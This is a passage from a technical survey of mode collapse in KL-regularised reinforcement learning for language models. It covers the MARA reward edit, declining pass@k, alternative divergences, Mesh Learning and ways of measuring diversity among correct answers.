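In the paper's example, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the reference log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. The two outputs are equally likely under the target when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value, the output that is more common under the reference is more likely, and below it, the one with the higher reward is. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a distribution over 100 tokens and saw this switch happen between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. At β = 0.15, multiplying the rewards by more than 1.14 would also make the higher-reward output more likely.

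Rescaling can explain lost variety when the reward gives good answers different scores, but not among equally correct answers if training reaches the target distribution. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), says the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This claim holds for graded rewards with a small β but is too strong for pass/fail rewards.

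### Editing the reward to even out good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts from the target they want and works back to a reward that produces it:

1. Sample a batch of outputs and score them.
2. Set a threshold τ for a good output. If the range of rewards is known, τ can be a constant. Otherwise it can be an upper percentile of the batch.
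3. Among the outputs that score at least τ, choose the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of every good output y with r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
5. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual with the same β.

The bonus in step 4 exactly cancels a good output's low reference probability. Before normalisation, every good output has the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β), and the other outputs keep their usual weights.

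In the earlier four-answer example, with a threshold of 1, answer 2 is the anchor. At β = 1 the rewards change from 0, 1, 1 and 2 to 0, 1, 1.69 and 2.79.

| Target | Answer 1 (r = 0) | Answer 2 (r = 1) | Answer 3 (r = 1) | Answer 4 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| MARA, β = 1 | 0.170 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 |
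| MARA, β = 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

With MARA, a small β removes the bad answer without concentrating the target on one good answer. However, the target no longer distinguishes a good answer from a better one, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

No multiplier on the reward could have the same effect as MARA, because multiplying the reward leaves the probabilities of answers 2 and 3 in a 2:1 ratio, even though GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as a modification that "rescales rewards". In terms of the tempered and tilted family, MARA sets the power on the prior to zero among good outputs.

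Rescaling the edited rewards later can undo this. If the training program multiplies them by c, the probabilities of good outputs become proportional to π_ref^(1 − c). At c = 0.5, part of the old imbalance returns. At c = 2, the order reverses, so answer 3 becomes twice as likely as answer 2. GRPO rescales rewards in this way when it divides by a standard deviation. The paper also gives a version that avoids the problem by assigning every good output the anchor's reward and using the anchor's reference probability to compute the penalty. The two versions are equivalent under reverse KL without rescaling, but the second keeps good outputs equally likely at any multiplier.

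For long texts, the exact MARA target is undesirable because it is uniform over outputs rather than ideas. If a check covers only the final answer, most of the texts that pass it contain rambling or gibberish before that answer, and the target gives each of them the same probability as a clear solution. Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus had the same problem. MARA probably works in practice because training starts from the reference model and rewards only outputs that the model samples.

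### Tests on numbers, chat and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With ordinary training at β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to give. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers at nearly equal rates and still learned the format.

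The target distribution does not explain why the ordinary runs collapsed. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the original model's odds between them at every β. The ordinary runs settled on different answers, so they cannot all have reached the target. The experiment is good evidence that MARA helps, but it suggests that collapse under pass/fail rewards happens because training misses the target.

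The second test used graded rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts against a reward model, then drew ten answers to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. They added MARA to an RLOO-type algorithm. RLOO is similar to GRPO and subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Semantic distance | Distinct answers out of 10 |
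|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the test reward and two of the three measures of variety. The third, semantic distance (the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings), did not improve and stayed below its value before training. The standard error of each count of distinct answers is about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead is too small to mean much. The forward-KL version's lead is more convincing.

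The molecule experiments change the reward scale directly, which is rare. The researchers added MARA to REINVENT, an algorithm that trains a language model to write chemical formulas. REINVENT multiplies the reward by a number σ before weighing it against the pretrained model, so σ acts as λ. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and each run could score up to 10,000 molecules. The table gives results for the first of two tasks, averaged over five seeds. "Good" molecules scored above 0.80, and the structural count is the number of good molecules that differ substantially from one another.

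| σ | REINVENT: good molecules | REINVENT: structural count | With MARA: good molecules | With MARA: structural count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6,569 | 67 | 6,834 | 59 |
| 256 | 6,618 | 57 | 6,750 | 60 |
| 512 | 6,746 | 55 | 6,793 | 60 |

Quadrupling the reward in ordinary REINVENT produced slightly more good molecules but 18% fewer structural types, while MARA's count of types stayed flat, as expected from the two target distributions. The second task did not show this pattern. REINVENT's count fell only from 35 to 33, while MARA's fell from 36 to 31. MARA found more good molecules in all four comparisons at σ = 128, but in only five of the eight at larger σ. The experiments modestly support the theory and show that even a fourfold rescaling can have little visible effect when σ is already large.

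### Falling success over many attempts

In mathematics and programming, researchers usually look for lost variety in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Given n samples, of which c are correct, the unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 256 samples are correct, pass@16 is about 12%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained on pass/fail rewards solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when given many. The pattern held across several model families and algorithms, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The researchers also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base model limits what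 this training can achieve.

The exact target never lowers the pass rate on a training prompt, so a decline there must have another cause. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the decline in pass@k as probability moving between prompts and rejects the idea of an absolute ceiling.

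*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. Pass@256 can therefore fall even as a model learns new solutions. The researchers blame the decline on continued updates on problems that the model already solves reliably. When they restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

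The decline does not always occur, and the prompt format can distort the comparison between the base and trained models. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a format that suppressed the base model's reasoning made training seem to add many new solutions. When both models used the same reasoning format, pass@1 rose by 7.2 percentage points, while pass@256 on the harder problems stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value.

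### Expected reward as the cause

If training misses the target, the explanation may lie in how it gets there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward causes collapse even with perfect exploration. They group outputs by outcome, such as the final answer, and give each outcome its own adjustable score. Under gradient ascent, the log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

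p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. With equal rewards, the likelier outcome gains faster.

Solving this equation for the earlier toy case, with three passing outputs, two failing ones and no penalty, shows when the variety disappears:

| Pass rate | Share of correct outputs: most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 44% | 36% | 20% |
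| 94% | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 99% | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| 99.8% | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Most of the concentration happens after the pass rate exceeds 90%, which fits the overtraining explanation. Multiplying the reward makes the model follow the same path faster.

With equal rewards and any β above zero, the optimum has the shares in the first row, so Sinha and colleagues' further claim that a KL penalty merely opposes the collapse is too strong as a claim about the optimum. It may well describe a real run, though, because when β is small, the reward drives the early updates, and the rarer answers may have almost disappeared from the samples by the time the penalty matters. A larger reward scale can therefore reduce variety among equally correct answers in a run of limited length, even though the target's odds between them stay the same. Dymetman's bigram experiment collapsed at large λ partly for this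 reason.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by the fraction of outputs in the group that give the same answer. If six of eight outputs answer A, two answer B, and both answers are correct with a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B. The group mean is 2, so the update makes A less likely and B more likely.

This update follows the gradient of Σ r_i·log p_i. Without a penalty, it settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Multiplying every reward by the same factor therefore changes nothing, but adding a constant does. For example, rewards of 1 and 2 give odds of 1:2, and adding 1 to both gives 2:3. The standard target changes when rewards are multiplied, but not when a constant is added. With a KL penalty, a larger multiplier moves this update's optimum from the reference towards probabilities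 proportional to the rewards, but never concentrates it on the best outcome.

On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid answers, models trained with the new method found a much larger share of those answers than models trained with GRPO: 44% against 16% for causal graphs, 90% against 32% for three-dimensional structures, and 61% against 10% for logical rules. The molecule results are harder to judge, because an unusually weak baseline may account for part of the gain. On one task, ordinary REINVENT found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations, against 1,478 with the new method. In GX-Chen and colleagues' version of that task, ordinary REINVENT needed only 1,427 evaluations to find 100.

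### Choosing another divergence

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept the filtered model as the right target and blame the divergence that training uses to approach it. They replace reverse KL with a family of divergences governed by a number α. As α approaches 1, the method behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning, and at α = 0 it minimises the forward KL from the filtered model. Each output receives the training signal

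min((p*(y|x)/π(y|x))^(1 − α) − 1, 10)

where p* is the filtered model. A wrong output always gets −1. Suppose the filtered model gives a correct output a probability of 0.2. At α = 0.5, the signal is +1 if the trained model gives that output only 0.05, and −0.5 if it gives it 0.8. At α = 0.999 both signals are almost zero, so only correctness matters.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean, then sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 held-out theorems. GRPO without a penalty had a much higher single-attempt success rate (pass@1) than the original model, but the original overtook it by pass@16. Training with α = 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of all the methods and still improved pass@1 considerably. Training with α of at least 0.995 matched the pass@1 of ordinary reinforcement learning.

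Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. Their comparison more strongly supports a simpler point, that a modest penalty protected variety here but lowered pass@1 somewhat. The GRPO run that lost coverage had β = 0, so it had no target p_λ. A run with β = 0.1 largely kept its coverage, although the target at that setting solves a training problem 99.6% of the time even if the reference solves it only 1% of the time. They also suggest raising α gradually during training to learn whether the path or the final optimum matters more. Rescaling the reward has no effect on their method, since the filtered model depends only on which outputs pass.

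Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep the reward but change the penalty to forward KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence. They compute it on samples from the initial model, so that training keeps rehearsing what that model could do. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty is β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds favoring the higher-reward output are about 200:1, compared with e¹⁰⁰:1 under reverse KL. Doubling the reward roughly doubles the odds under forward KL but squares them under reverse KL. Forward KL is therefore much less sensitive to reward scale, but like reverse KL, it keeps the reference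 model's odds between equally rewarded outputs. With pass/fail rewards, the benefit that Li and colleagues found probably comes from the rehearsal.

### Competition between strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study a more drastic failure, in which accuracy itself suddenly drops late in training. They define a strategy as a group of outputs that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that, under assumptions about step size and output length, GRPO and two related methods concentrate on one strategy per prompt. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to stay accurate, and argue that accuracy drops because training leaves the model with too few.

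Another of their theorems shows that, in training with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, almost all the probability goes to the best strategy once its reward lead over the second-best, divided by β, passes a threshold. A larger reward scale should therefore make collapse more likely. But the theorem treats each strategy as a single choice. Suppose the reference uses algebra and geometry equally often, algebra succeeds 80% of the time and geometry 70%, and β = 0.01. If each strategy's reward is its average success rate, the target favours algebra by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If the model can instead separate successful outputs from failures within each strategy, the exact target favours algebra by only 8 to 7, because its main effect is to remove failures. The theorem applies best to models that cannot make that separation.

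The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four different solution methods for each problem. It adds a penalty when the correct outputs of one method gain more log-probability, relative to the reference, than those of another. At the exact pass/fail target, all correct outputs to a prompt have gained the same amount, so this penalty is zero. Mesh Learning thus pushes training back towards a property that the standard target already has.

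On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO, whether or not GRPO included a KL penalty. Over 128 attempts, its success rate with Mesh Learning was 32.6 points higher than with the best baseline. Adding the method prompts without the balancing penalty brought little or no gain. The size of the advantage is uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems a year. Mesh Learning also did best on the larger MATH-500 test, scoring 86.8% against 84.3% for the strongest baseline without the method prompts.

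Some training methods have a target that is less varied than the reference, even among correct answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies one such method, in which a copy of the model is given a correct answer and guides the model's own attempts token by token. Common answers are more likely to serve as the example, and the copy assigns higher probability to attempts that resemble the example. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed onto one of them at every β, while GRPO covered both at any β above zero. The optimum of self-distillation has no reward term, so the reward scale neither causes this loss of diversity nor can be adjusted to fix it.

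### Measuring variety among good answers

Total entropy falls when a model stops giving wrong answers, so it is a poor measure of lost variety. Entropy over only the correct answers is a better one. Suppose the reference model's correct answers split 70:30 between two possibilities, which gives an entropy of 0.61 nats. If a model trained with a pass/fail reward splits them 99:1, the entropy is 0.06 nats. The exact target keeps the 70:30 split at every reward scale, so rescaling the reward cannot explain the difference. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which here falls from 1.84 to 1.06.

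Counting distinct correct answers is simpler, but the count grows with the number of correct samples. If the reference model gets 10 of 100 attempts right and the trained model gets 90, the trained model has nine times as many chances to produce a new correct answer. A fair comparison uses the same number of correct outputs from each model. Pass@k doesn't measure diversity, since a model that always gives the same correct solution to each problem scores 100% at every k.

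Results also depend on the level at which variety is measured. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, GRPO increased the variety of word sequences but reduced semantic distance, so the model expressed a narrower range of meanings in more varied wording. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token-level entropy captured neither the variety of strategies nor the rate at which extra samples solved new problems. Kruszewski and colleagues measured variety in proofs by the proof commands and earlier theorems each attempt used. Models with more variety in these tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

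### When less variety is better

Variety has little value when a user sees only one answer and the model can already produce it reliably. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that sharpening helps on easy prompts, but that entropy needs to be preserved on prompts at the edge of a model's ability. A single β cannot do both well, so a team that knows the reference model's pass rates could use a larger β or a diversity-preserving method only on the hard prompts.

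Strict rules are another exception. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that accepting weaker adherence to a check to preserve diversity does little harm in theorem proving but could matter more when the check enforces a behavioural policy. If 5% of outputs break a rule instead of 0.1%, a million requests produce 50,000 breaches instead of 1,000.

Methods that spread probability evenly also depend heavily on an accurate reward. Sinha and colleagues note that such methods can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward fails to penalise them, and recommend toxicity filters for molecules and separate constraints on accuracy and harm for language models. MARA has the same risk, because a strange text that a reward model mistakenly scores above the threshold gets the same target probability as the best answer.
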